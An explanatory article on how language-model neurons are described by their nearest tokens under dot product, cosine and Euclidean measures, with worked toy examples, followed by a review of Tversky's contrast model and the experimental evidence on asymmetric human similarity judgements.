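# Tversky's contrast model versus cosine similarity for explaining neurons by their nearest tokens

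## How a neuron is described by its nearest tokens

A language model is a large neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It does part of its computation in small units called neurons. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. Neurons come without labels, so a researcher who wants to know what one responds to usually makes a list of words, either those that activate it most or those whose vectors lie nearest to its weights. Researchers almost always measure nearness with a dot product, a cosine or a Euclidean distance. All three are symmetric, so a is as near to b as b is to a.

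The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that people judge similarity by weighing the features two things share against the features only one of them has, and that the judgment can depend on which thing they compare with which. A neuron's list of nearest tokens is meant to tell a person what the neuron is about, so a rule based on human judgment might produce a better list. Whether it would depends on what the existing lists measure, which varies from list to list.

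### Tokens, embeddings and neurons

A language model's input and output are tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The smallest GPT-2 model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and stores an embedding for each, a vector of 768 numbers that represents the token. At every position in a text, the model starts with the embedding of the token there and passes it through the layers as a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions. Feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons, work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model scores every token by taking the dot product of the running vector with that token's output embedding. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, while other models,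 such as the Pythia family, keep two separate sets.

A simple neuron consists of two vectors with as many dimensions as the running vector. Its reading weights k determine how strongly it responds, and its writing weights v determine what it adds. For a running vector x, the neuron's activation is

a = φ(k · x)

and the neuron adds a × v to the running vector. Here φ is a fixed function; the simplest one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the whole feed-forward layer as a sum of such terms, one per neuron, leaving out constant bias terms.

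In a toy model whose running vector x has two dimensions, suppose a neuron has k = (2, 1) and v = (−0.1, 0.2). The current token is *coffee*, whose embedding is (2, 2), and no other layer has changed the running vector yet, so x is still (2, 2). Then k · x = 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the activation is also 6. The neuron adds 6 × (−0.1, 0.2) = (−0.6, 1.2) to the running vector, which becomes (1.4, 3.2).

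Most current models use gated neurons, which have two reading vectors and a product as their activation, φ(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x). *Prox* (2026) names one gated design, SwiGLU, as the most widely adopted today and lists Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral among the models that use it. The second factor can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its writing weights instead of adding them. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found that strong activations of both signs occur, although one sign is often much stronger and easier to interpret. A gated neuron may therefore need a separate list of nearest tokens for each sign.

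Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for such neurons, gives separate first, second and third meanings for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, where an earlier method gave a single description. A single list of top tokens mixes these meanings or shows only the strongest.

### Three measures of nearness

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so the score depends only on the angle between them and ranges from −1 to 1. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the points the two vectors represent, and a small distance means high similarity. The values for four tokens of the toy model are as follows.

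| Token | Embedding | Dot product with k | Cosine with k | Distance from k | Dot product with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| juice | (4, 0) | 8 | 0.89 | 2.24 | −0.4 |
| coffee | (2, 2) | 6 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.2 |
| tea | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0 |
| cup | (−1, 3) | 1 | 0.14 | 3.61 | 0.7 |

The dot product ranks *juice* first because its vector is long. Cosine ranks *tea* first because its vector points in exactly the same direction as k, and cosine ignores length. Distance ranks *coffee* first because its vector lies closest to k, though it is neither perfectly aligned nor especially long. The same neuron therefore has three different nearest tokens in the same vocabulary, depending on the measure.

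The disagreement comes entirely from the lengths of the token vectors. For a token vector t,

‖k − t‖² = ‖k‖² + ‖t‖² − 2(k · t).

If every token vector has the same length c, the first two terms of the squared distance are the same for all tokens, so the token with the smallest distance has the largest dot product. The cosine is then the dot product divided by the constant ‖k‖c, so it gives the same order. If the lengths differ, the three rankings may still agree for a particular k, but not for every k. For example, if a is longer than b, we can choose a k whose dot product with a is only slightly larger than its dot product with b. The dot product then ranks a first, but distance ranks b first because a's extra length adds more to the squared distance than its larger dot product subtracts.

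Multiplying the reading weights k by three doesn't change the rankings by dot product or cosine, but it moves *juice* to the top of the ranking by distance, because the longer k is closer to tokens with longer vectors.

The choice between cosine and the dot product depends partly on whether the question is about a neuron's input or its output. A real model rescales the running vector before a feed-forward layer processes it. Under the common scheme called RMSNorm, the result always has the same length, apart from learned weights that one can fold into k. For a simple neuron, k · x is then a constant times the cosine between k and the running vector, so cosine is the right measure for ranking what excites it. With rescaling, the toy neuron would respond most to *tea*. At the output end, the model does not rescale the token vectors, so the dot product is the right measure, and cosine would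 discard the vectors' lengths, which the model uses.

### Top-activating tokens

To find what excites a neuron, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the neuron's activation at every position and keep the positions where it is highest. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, call this procedure MaxAct and describe it as the common method in automated pipelines, in which a second language model reads the top passages and writes a description. To get a ranking of tokens out of it, one can average over all the positions where a token occurs:

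A(t) = mean of φ(k · x_p) over all positions p that hold token t.

In *Neuropsychology of AI*, Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) used this averaged form on the first two layers of GPT-2 XL. For each of 12,800 neurons, they kept the hundred tokens with the highest mean activation. An earlier OpenAI project had shown GPT-4 only the five passages with the highest activations, and Pichat and colleagues thought that so few extreme cases would capture only a narrow part of what a neuron responds to. But they acknowledge that averaging favours tokens that activate the neuron in any context and obscures those that do so only in a particular one.

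A list of nearest tokens can leave out much of what matters about a neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) traces how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. One neuron in layer 23 has an automatic description, derived from its activations, that amounts to the word "is" when it refers to a state capital. A list of its nearest tokens would presumably start with "is", and the reader would learn almost nothing from it. Yet scaling this neuron's activation could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the paper's 50 questions.

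So the procedure shows which inputs make the neuron fire within the text the researcher chose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that different datasets can lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same unit, and that a unit can look dead only because nothing in the sample activates it.

### Tokens that match the reading weights

A cheaper approach uses no text at all. One multiplies the reading weights by each token's input embedding e_t and sorts the scores:

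R(t) = e_t · k.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended to the reading weights an approach that already existed for the writing weights. Their justification starts from the product that the neuron computes and rewrites it as a sum over the vocabulary:

x · k = Σ_t (x · e_t)(k · e′_t),

where the vectors e′_t come from an inverse of the embedding matrix. Each token contributes its score in the running vector times its score in the reading weights, so a token with a high second factor is one whose presence in the running vector drives the activation up. In practice Dar and colleagues put e_t in place of e′_t. Nobody can read a sorted list of 50,000 tokens, and they found that the top few entries of the exact version represent the vector badly, while the plain embeddings do tolerably well in GPT-2 medium and similar models.

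R(t) shows which token directions the neuron is tuned to. It directly predicts the activation only where the running vector is still a bare embedding, which is at best the bottom of the model. Higher up, attention has mixed in the context, and near the top the running vector increasingly represents a guess about the next token. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 28 of OLMo-7B whose reading weights both match *well*. In a sample of 20 million tokens, its strongest positive activation was on the *Oh* in "Oh, well". A list of top-activating tokens would therefore start with *Oh*, while a list based on the reading weights would start with *well*, and both lists would be correct.

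For this neuron, Gerstner and Schütze compared the reading weights with the output embeddings, which suits a late layer. The choice of embeddings matters in a model that has separate input and output embeddings. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured the cosine between a token's input and output embeddings in six Pythia models and found averages of 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.04 to 0.16 for randomly mismatched pairs. A token's two embeddings are therefore clearly related, but a neuron's nearest tokens in one set need not be its nearest in the other.

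In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) apply this projection to the gate vector and the writing vector of gated neurons. They use layers where they consider the comparison with the vocabulary sound: layers 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and layers 4 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, which shares one set of token vectors between input and output. Their method searches for directions close to the neuron's weights that score very high on a few tokens and near average on the rest, on the theory that each such direction isolates one meaning of a polysemantic neuron. Repeatedly taking and masking the top tokens of the raw projection, a simpler alternative, did no better than chance in their tests on Gemma-2. This suggests that going further down a nearest-token list does not separate a neuron's meanings.

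### Tokens that the writing weights promote

The same multiplication works on the other side of the neuron. With u_t for the output embedding of token t, the score is

W(t) = u_t · v.

Geva and colleagues derived this description from the way the model computes probabilities. Before normalisation, the weight of token t as the next token is exp(u_t · x). When the neuron adds a × v to x, it multiplies this weight by exp(a × W(t)), where W(t) = u_t · v. If the activation a is positive, tokens with higher W(t) are therefore multiplied by larger factors, whatever the input. If the toy model's input and output embeddings are the same, then after *coffee*, with an activation of 6, the neuron multiplies the weight of *cup* by about 67 and that of *coffee* by 3.3, leaves *tea* unchanged, and cuts *juice* to about a tenth.

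The lists from real models are often readable. One neuron of GPT-2 promotes *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea*, *soda*, *burgers*, *bar* and *sushi*, and another promotes *which*, *whose*, *whom* and *where*. Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of 120 neurons from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM. The students could assign 37% of GPT-2's top tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. For WikiLM the figures were 55% and 23%. The lists therefore carry information, but most of the tokens on GPT-2's lists fitted no pattern the students could name. The researchers regard their figures as an underestimate, because the task is hard for people who see tokens without context.

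W(t) describes the neuron's direct effect on the output, ignoring any later layers. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) examined every neuron in three copies of a 405-million-parameter model that they had trained themselves. Only about one neuron in twelve moved the next-token scores by more than a threshold they chose, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. The rest had their effect mainly through neurons in later layers. The fraction may differ with another threshold or in larger, more current models, but the concentration in late layers fits what others report. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) adds that later layers alter a neuron's effect differently in different contexts. Across seven numerical intervals in its prompts, the direct effects of a neuron's write pointed in nearly the same direction, with mean cosines of at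 least 0.99, whereas the mean cosines for the full effects were only 0.53 to 0.78.

### Tokens nearest to a whole running vector

A related technique looks up the tokens nearest to an entire running vector, which papers often call an activation vector. The simplest form, the logit lens, treats the vector at some middle layer as if it were the final one and multiplies it by the output embeddings. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* refines this into what it calls the Jacobian lens. Its researchers measure how a small change in the running vector at a given layer alters the final running vector at the same and later positions, average the result over a thousand prompts, and obtain one matrix J per layer. The token scores are then

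softmax(W_U norm(J h)),

where h is the running vector, norm is the model's final rescaling, W_U is the table of output embeddings and softmax turns scores into probabilities. When Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 counted to five on request, the lens showed *halfway* and *done* among its top tokens, words that occurred in neither the prompt nor the answer. In roughly the first third of the layers the lists were mostly noise.

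Such a list describes the model's state at one position, to which a great many neurons have contributed. It shows which words that state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, but a researcher cannot attribute any of them to a particular neuron from the list alone.

### Reading one thing and writing another

The tokens that activate a neuron may have little to do with the tokens it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a unit that activates on text about business and financial competition and promotes the concept of war. Either description alone would be misleading, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". In their tests, descriptions based on top-activating text better predicted what triggers a unit, descriptions based on promoted tokens better predicted its effect, and combining the two generally beat either alone. Gerstner and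 Schütze found a neuron in OLMo-7B that activates when the model is likely to predict *today* or *nowadays* and then promotes *these*, as the beginning of "these days".

Gerstner and Schütze measured how neurons' reading and writing sides relate by computing the cosines between their reading and writing vectors in 12 gated models. In Llama-3.2-3B, three quarters of the neurons had writing weights whose cosine with each reading vector stayed within ±0.5. By this fairly loose standard, those neurons write in a direction they do not read. Across the 12 models, the typical cosine between w_in and v was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last ones. Oh and colleagues, whose main models have no gates, found that 83% of neurons had a negative cosine between their writing weights and what they respond to. The share was one half at the start of training, so the network learns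 this opposition. The two results differ for the early layers, where Gerstner and Schütze had already observed that older, ungated models behave differently.

The two lists differ because the neuron has different weights for reading and writing, k and v, and the researcher compares tokens first with one and then with the other. This can happen even with a symmetric measure. In the toy model, the dot product ranks *juice* first on the reading side and last on the writing side. Conversely, if a neuron had identical reading and writing weights and the model used one set of token vectors, any measure applied in the same way to both sides, even an asymmetric one, would return the same list twice. The direction from input to output comes from the model's architecture, whereas the asymmetry Tversky described concerns a single pair of objects, each with its own features, and what happens when a person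 reverses the order in which the two are compared.

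## Tversky's contrast model and what it assumes

In the 1970s most psychologists represented objects as points in a space and modelled dissimilarity as the distance between them. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), Tversky presented his feature model as an alternative.

### Three axioms of distance

Any distance δ satisfies three axioms:

- minimality: δ(a,b) ≥ δ(a,a) = 0
- symmetry: δ(a,b) = δ(b,a)
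- the triangle inequality: δ(a,b) + δ(b,c) ≥ δ(a,c)

Minimality implies that every object is equally similar to itself. But the probability that people call two identical stimuli "the same" varies across stimuli, and in recognition experiments people often identify an object as a particular other object more frequently than as itself. Minimality therefore fails if these probabilities measure similarity.

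Tversky's objection to symmetry starts from ordinary speech. People say that an ellipse is like a circle and that North Korea is like China, but rarely the reverse. In "a is like b", a is the subject and b the referent, and speakers tend to choose the more prominent thing as the referent. Tversky argued that the direction of the comparison also affects how similar people judge the two things to be.

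Tversky adapted an example from William James to argue against the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because the two are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He added that such examples do not necessarily refute the inequality, because it involves adding distances, and ratings seldom have a meaningful zero point. Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of Jamaica and Cuba as 2, that of Cuba and Russia as 3, and that of Jamaica and Russia as 9. These ratings violate the inequality, since 2 + 3 is less than 9. Adding 5 to every rating gives 7, 8 and 14, which satisfy it, although the differences between the ratings stay the same.

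To test the inequality, one has to assume something more about the scale. Tversky and Gati, in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, combined it with the assumption that distances add up along a line. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, assumed instead that similarity falls exponentially with distance, which turns the inequality into

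Sim(a,c) ≥ Sim(a,b) × Sim(b,c).

For Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, 41.4% of 191 participants gave ratings that violated this condition, compared with the 25% that random ratings would produce. The rate was significantly above 25% for only four of 19 sets of countries and ten of 21 sets of other things, although the researchers chose every set to make violations likely. So people sometimes violate the condition, but converting distance to similarity with a different function could give a weaker condition that the same ratings satisfy.

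These objections apply to the usual measures for tokens to different degrees. Euclidean distance satisfies all three axioms. Cosine gives every vector a similarity of 1 with itself, but it can represent the Jamaica example. If the vectors for Jamaica and Russia are at right angles and Cuba's lies halfway between them, the cosines are 0.71 for each pair that includes Cuba and 0 for Jamaica and Russia. With the dot product, a vector may not be most similar to itself. In the toy model, *tea* has a dot product of 1.25 with itself and 4 with *juice*. Symmetry is the only property Tversky rejected that all three measures share.

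### Objects as sets of features

Tversky's model represents each object as a set of features, with A the set for object a and B the set for object b. A feature can be a part (such as a mouth), a concrete property (such as colour) or an abstract property (such as complexity). Sets can also represent quantities. For example, a louder tone can have all the features of a softer tone plus others.

People know a great deal about a country or a piece of furniture, but when they judge its similarity to something else, they first extract a short list of relevant features and then compare only those. The set A is this list for the object a. The model describes the comparison but doesn't explain how people extract the features.

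*On the similarity of features* (1988) criticises this division of labour, arguing that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can define them in advance or independently of context. If so, the model presupposes some of what it should explain. Pothos, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2015), in *Progress and current challenges with the quantum similarity model*, add that Tversky did not consider how features depend on one another. They also note that two men with black hair are more alike than a man with black hair and a man with black shoes. A feature list that included "black" without recording what was black would treat both pairs the same.

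Given the feature sets, Tversky makes three main assumptions about how people order pairs of objects by similarity.

Under the **matching** assumption, the similarity of a to b depends only on the features they share (A∩B), the features only a has (A−B) and the features only b has (B−A). Features that neither object has do not affect the similarity.

**Monotonicity** means that similarity increases when shared features are added or distinctive ones are removed. If the features of block letters are their straight lines, E is more similar to F than to I, because E shares more lines with F and has fewer that F lacks. The letter I is more similar to F than to E, because it shares one line with each but E has more lines that are missing from I.

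**Independence.** The combined effect of any two of these components does not depend on the third. Suppose two faces share a round outline and only the first smiles, while two other faces share a sharp outline and only the first frowns. In both pairs, only the second face has straight eyebrows. If people find the round pair more similar than the sharp pair, they must still do so when curved eyebrows replace the straight ones in both pairs.

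The last two assumptions are technical. Solvability requires that the set of objects contain the combinations of features that the proof needs. Invariance requires that equal differences between feature sets remain equal whether the features are shared or distinctive, so both can be measured on one scale.

### The contrast model and the ratio model

From these five assumptions, Tversky proved that there is a scale S that orders all pairs of objects exactly as people do and has the form

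S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A),

where θ, α and β are constants that are not negative, and f gives each set of features a weight that is not negative. This is the contrast model. The theorem takes for granted both the feature sets and an ordering that obeys the assumptions. Every test of the assumptions is therefore also a test of the features a researcher has chosen, and independence may hold for one choice and fail for another. Tversky compared his result to the theorem that derives expected utility from preferences between gambles, and conceded that describing objects by features is perhaps more problematic than describing gambles by probabilities. Anyone who wants to apply the model to tokens and neurons has to find their features by some other means.

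The theorem also does not establish that weights add up. That requires additivity, the assumption that f(X∪Y) = f(X) + f(Y) when X and Y have no features in common. Tversky assumes additivity where he needs it, and Osherson (1987) later derived an additive version of the model from a new set of axioms in *New axioms for the contrast model of similarity*.

Tversky proposed a second formula, the ratio model:

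S(a,b) = f(A∩B) / [f(A∩B) + αf(A−B) + βf(B−A)].

The ratio model's values lie between 0 and 1, while the contrast model's values have no fixed limits and can be negative. If f is additive, several older measures are special cases of the ratio model. With α = β = 1, it gives the Jaccard index, which is the weight of the shared features divided by the weight of all features that either object has. With α = 1 and β = 0, it gives the share of a's features that b also has.

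The ratio model does not follow from the theorem, because it can violate independence. Let α = β = 1 and consider two pairs. In the first, the shared features weigh 1 and a's own features weigh 1. In the second, the shared features weigh 3 and a's own features weigh 4. If b has no features of its own in either pair, the ratio model scores them 1/2 and 3/7, so the first pair is more similar. If b's own features weigh 3 in both pairs, the scores are 1/5 and 3/10, and the order reverses. The contrast model with θ = 1 ranks the first pair higher in both cases, with scores of 0 and −1 in the first case and −3 and −4 in the second. The two models can therefore rank pairs differently from the same features and weights. *Towards a conscious choice of a similarity measure* uses Tversky's method to work out which conditions an ordering must satisfy for a given measure to represent it, focusing on different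 forms of independence.

### What the weights mean

The function f measures salience, or how much a feature stands out. Tversky lists intensity, frequency, familiarity, good form and informational content among the things that increase it. f(A) is the salience of the whole object. When we compare an object with itself, there are no distinctive features and the contrast model gives θf(A), so salient objects are more similar to themselves than less salient objects are to themselves.

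The constants θ, α and β depend on the task. If α and β are zero, only shared features count. If θ is zero and α = β = 1, the dissimilarity of two objects is the total weight of their distinctive features. With an additive f, this special case satisfies all three axioms of distance, so the contrast model includes some distances.

Tversky and Gati, in *Studies of Similarity*, showed that the weight of shared features depends on the question. They gave Israeli students 20 sets of two pairs of countries, one pair well known and one less so. Thirty students chose the more similar pair in each set, and thirty others chose the more different pair. In the set that compared West and East Germany with Ceylon and Nepal, 67% of the first group chose the two Germanys as more similar, and 70% of the second group chose them as more different. Judged difference was therefore not simply the opposite of judged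 similarity. The students knew many features that the two Germanys shared and many that set them apart, so the result makes sense if people give shared features more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference.

Tversky tested the model more directly by having 40 people list the features of 12 vehicles, with 70 seconds for each, while 48 others rated the similarity of all 66 pairs. Simple counts of shared and distinctive features, combined as in the contrast model, correlated 0.72 with the ratings. Also accounting for how many people had mentioned each feature raised the correlation to 0.87. So features that people list without seeing the ratings predict them fairly well. Navarro and Lee's *Commonalities and Distinctions in Featural Stimulus Representations* is less favourable to the model. It compared four feature models on data about 16 nations and found that both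 shared and distinctive features mattered, but the contrast model seemed unable to express their roles properly.

### Why the order of comparison matters

When a person reverses a comparison, the shared features stay the same and the two sets of distinctive features trade places:

S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

S(b,a) = θf(A∩B) − αf(B−A) − βf(A−B)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

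S(a,b) − S(b,a) = (α − β)(f(B−A) − f(A−B)).

If f is additive, then f(A) = f(A∩B) + f(A−B) and f(B) = f(A∩B) + f(B−A). The shared part cancels when we subtract f(A) from f(B), so

S(a,b) − S(b,a) = (α − β)(f(B) − f(A)).

The judgment is therefore symmetric if α = β or if the two objects are equally salient. Otherwise it is asymmetric, and the direction depends on whether α or β is larger, which the theorem does not specify. Tversky's focusing hypothesis is that someone judging how similar a is to b concentrates on a, the subject, so a's distinctive features count for more and α is greater than β. The less salient object is then judged more similar to the more salient one than the other way round. When people judge how similar a and b are to each other, neither is the subject, so he expected α and β to be equal.

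Tversky and Gati give the example of a toy train, which is quite similar to a real train because the real train has most of its features. A real train is less similar to a toy train because it has many features that the toy lacks. Suppose the shared features weigh 5, the toy's own features 1 and the real train's own features 4. The toy's salience is then 6 and the real train's is 9. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2,

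S(toy, real) = 5 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 3.4

S(real, toy) = 5 − 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.6.

The difference of 1.8 matches the formula, (0.8 − 0.2) × (9 − 6). If α and β were both 0.5, the similarity would be 2.5 in either direction. With the original α and β, the ratio model gives 0.76 when the toy is the subject and 0.60 when the real train is.

In the contrast model, the size of the asymmetry depends only on the difference in salience. Two objects with saliences of 6 and 9 and nothing in common would still score −6.6 in one direction and −8.4 in the other, a difference of 1.8. The ratio model would score them 0 in both directions, which seems more sensible for objects that share nothing.

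The students' ratings of countries and figures went in the predicted direction on average, though Tversky and Gati called the effects relatively small. To compare a neuron with a token, a researcher would first have to decide which is the subject, and that choice could affect how the tokens rank.

### How context changes the weights

Part of a feature's salience comes from its intensity, such as the brightness of a light, and stays fairly stable. Another part depends on how useful the feature is for sorting the objects under consideration, which Tversky calls its diagnostic value. The feature "real" has no diagnostic value in a set of actual animals, because all of them have it. If the set also includes a centaur and a mermaid, "real" separates the actual animals from the legendary creatures. According to the diagnosticity principle, the feature's weight then increases, and the real animals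 should seem more similar to one another because they share it.

Tversky and Gati tested it with 16 pairs of neighbouring countries, which students rated for similarity on a 20-point scale. Some students saw only American or only European pairs, and others saw a mixed list with four of each. The features "American" and "European" distinguish between countries only in the mixed lists, where the average similarity was 0.57 points higher. Almost all of the increase came from the American pairs, which rose by about 1 point, while the European pairs rose by 0.14. The rating for Sweden and Norway fell from 17.1 to 15.0.

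In another experiment, students ranked England, Iran and either Syria or France by their similarity to Israel. Other students had sorted the same four countries into two pairs. When the set included Syria, 72% paired Israel with England, separating the Muslim countries from the others. When it included France, 84% paired Israel with Iran, separating the Middle East from Europe. The similarity rankings followed the same pattern. Replacing Syria with France lowered the share of students who ranked England first from 37.5% to 24.2% and raised Iran's share from 37.5% to 45.5%. Across 20 such sets, the average shift was 11 percentage points.

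The shifts for particular countries were less reliable. In one of Tversky's examples, 49% of students chose Sweden as most similar to Austria when the other options were Hungary and Poland, but only 14% did so when Norway replaced Poland. When Tversky and Gati had students rank the same countries, the difference was 3 points instead of 35.

There is also a simpler explanation for such shifts. People who think Austria most resembles a Scandinavian country will all choose Sweden if Norway is absent, but will split between the two if it is present. Sweden then gets fewer first choices even though nobody has changed their mind about it. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, removed this effect by checking only whether people ranked Sweden above Hungary, regardless of where they ranked Norway or Poland. When they ran the country experiment with Dutch students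 and American online workers, first choices shifted as Tversky had predicted, by 7.8 and 4.4 points on average, but the relative rankings of the two countries that were always present shifted by only −1.2 and 1.2 points. After the correction, an effect of 17.5 points remained in one of two further studies, with drawings of faces, but the four studies together showed no significant effect. Most of the original evidence for diagnosticity may therefore reflect split first choices.

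Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues (2022), in *Context effects in similarity judgments*, suggest that the effect is hard to replicate because an opposite effect competes with it. They showed 210 people a target spiral and asked which of three others was most similar to it. Two were equally far from the target in size, one larger and one smaller, and the third varied. When the third was about as close to the target as the option on its side, it took choices away from that option. When the third was clearly further away, it made the option on its side more popular than the one on the other side. Yearsley and colleagues point out that the options fall into the same groups in both cases, so Tversky's explanation can account for only one of the two effects.

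Diagnosticity changes the weights of features already on a fixed list. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, doubt that people work from such lists, and found that their choices can be circular. Their 58 students saw wedges that varied in size, angle and colour, and chose which of two was more similar to a standard. The students tended to choose B over A, C over B and A over C. Each time, the winner was much closer to the standard on one dimension and slightly further from it on the other two, and 61% of choices followed this pattern. No fixed similarity score for each wedge can produce this result, so the contrast model can do so only if f changes with every pair shown. A ranking that scores each token once, with the same f throughout, can't reproduce it.

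## How asymmetric human similarity judgements are

The contrast model allows the order of a comparison to change how similar two things seem. The effect is very large when people choose how to word a comparison. It is small when they rate similarity, and several later experiments failed to find it in ratings.

### Countries and figures

Tversky and Gati drew up 21 pairs of countries in which one was clearly more prominent, such as Belgium and Luxembourg. They asked 69 students which of two phrases they preferred for each pair. For one pair, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three chose the reverse. In each of the 21 pairs, most students preferred the phrase that put the more prominent country second, as the referent. The average majority was 92%, and the smallest was 66%, for the United States and the Soviet Union.

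Two other groups of 77 students rated the same pairs for similarity on a scale from 1 to 20, with each pair's order reversed between the groups. Ratings averaged only 0.42 points higher when the less prominent country was the subject, though the difference was statistically significant (t(20) = 2.92, p < 0.01). The similarity of North Korea to China was rated roughly 14, and that of China to North Korea roughly 13. For West Germany and Austria, the rating was higher when the more prominent country was the subject.

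When people must choose between two phrases, the results show how many prefer each one but give little information about how strongly they prefer it. Someone who finds one phrase only slightly more natural still has to pick it, so a weak preference that nearly everyone shares can produce a split of 66 to 3. The wording data are therefore compatible with a very small difference in judged similarity, or with none.

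When two groups of 23 students rated how different the countries were, they rated the prominent country as more different from the less prominent one than the reverse, by 0.63 points on average. Tversky also reports the same pattern for 16 pairs of geometric figures. In half of the pairs, one figure had a better form, and in the other half, the forms were about equally good but one figure was more complex. In every pair, most of the 69 people asked made the more salient figure the referent. Two other groups of 67 gave higher similarity ratings on average when the more salient figure was the referent (t(15) = 2.94).

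Tversky found further support in experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch on prototypes, the best examples of a category. Her participants preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". When she fixed one item at the centre of a semicircular board and asked people to place another at a fitting distance, they placed it closer if the fixed item was the prototype. Rosch explained this by the special role of prototypes. Tversky explained it by salience, which also implies an asymmetry between two items that are both far from the prototype, as long as one is more salient.

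### Letters and Morse signals

People also confuse some letters asymmetrically, for example by reading "a" as "b" more often than "b" as "a". That may only mean they prefer to answer "b". Tversky and Yoav Cohen avoided this problem by asking 32 people whether two block letters were identical. The letters appeared one after the other on a noisy background, for about a millisecond each. Participants knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance, and Tversky treated it as the referent.

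In 19 pairs, one letter contained all the lines of the other, as E contains F. Participants wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of trials when the letter with more lines was the standard, and in 12.4% when the letter with fewer lines was (t(31) = 4.41). The contrast model predicts this direction because the letter with more lines has more features. Participants didn't have to name a letter, so a preference for answering with particular letters can't explain the gap.

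The evidence from Morse code is larger but less direct. In the 1950s, Ernst Rothkopf played pairs of signals to 598 people and asked whether the two were the same. Of the 555 pairs whose signals differed in length, 336 got more "same" answers when the shorter signal came first, and 181 got fewer. The average difference was 3.3 percentage points, rising to 4.7 where the longer signal contained all of the shorter one. A later study with 32 artificial signals found a difference of 5.9 points.

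Neither study had a standard, so their designs did not determine which signal was the subject. Tversky assumed that longer signals are more salient and that people weight the subject more heavily. From the results, he then inferred that the first signal was the subject. If the asymmetry had gone the other way, he could have inferred that the second signal was the subject. The data therefore show that order matters, but they do not test the direction the model predicts.

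### Later attempts to find the effect in ratings

Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, set out to extend Tversky's result and were surprised not to find it. In their first experiment, 84 students rated the similarity of 12 pairs of countries and 12 pairs of animals on a scale from 1 to 9. Another 40 people had largely agreed on which animal was larger or fiercer and which country was larger or more populous. The similarity ratings were still almost identical in both directions, including for five pairs of countries from Tversky's list. Asking about similarity "with respect to size" made no difference either.

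The second experiment used 30 varied pairs, such as zebra and skunk, and 261 students. Aguilar and Medin measured prominence as Tversky and Gati had, by asking which item was more prominent and which wording people preferred. The two measures hardly agreed, although they had agreed almost perfectly in the original study. Together with preferred wordings for statements of difference, the two measures explained only 3% to 14% of the variance in how much the ratings changed with direction, and none of these results was statistically significant.

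Some of the students also listed the features they had considered. When they rated similarity, they listed more distinctive features for the subject than for the referent, with averages of 57 and 51 per pair. That fits Tversky's hypothesis that people focus on the subject. But the ratings showed no corresponding asymmetry, so the students may have focused more on the subject, as he proposed, without it changing their ratings.

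For the third experiment, Aguilar and Medin kept the 12 pairs with the clearest differences in prominence and had each participant rate both directions, one immediately after the other. This time the average rating was 4.22 when the prominent item was the referent and 3.97 when it was the subject. The difference went in the predicted direction for nine of the 12 pairs, about the same proportion as the 15 of 21 in Tversky's study.

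In *Reference-point Reasoning and Comparison Asymmetries*, Bowdle and Medin (2001) also had the same people rate both directions. They found the largest difference of all, with averages of 11.02 and 9.84 on a 20-point scale.

| Study | Pairs | Orders each person rated | Scale | Average difference in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Gati | 21 of countries | one | 1 to 20 | 0.42 |
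| Aguilar and Medin, first experiment, countries rated as a block | 12 of countries | one | 1 to 9 | 0.09 |
| Aguilar and Medin, second experiment, ratings only | 30 mixed | one | 1 to 9 | −0.06 |
| Aguilar and Medin, third experiment | 12 mixed | both | 1 to 9 | 0.25 |
| Bowdle and Medin | 32 mixed | both | 20 points | 1.18 |

Rating both orders may draw participants' attention to direction, as Aguilar and Medin intended. Seeing the same question twice with the items reversed may also suggest to them that the order is supposed to matter. The two experiments cannot separate these explanations.

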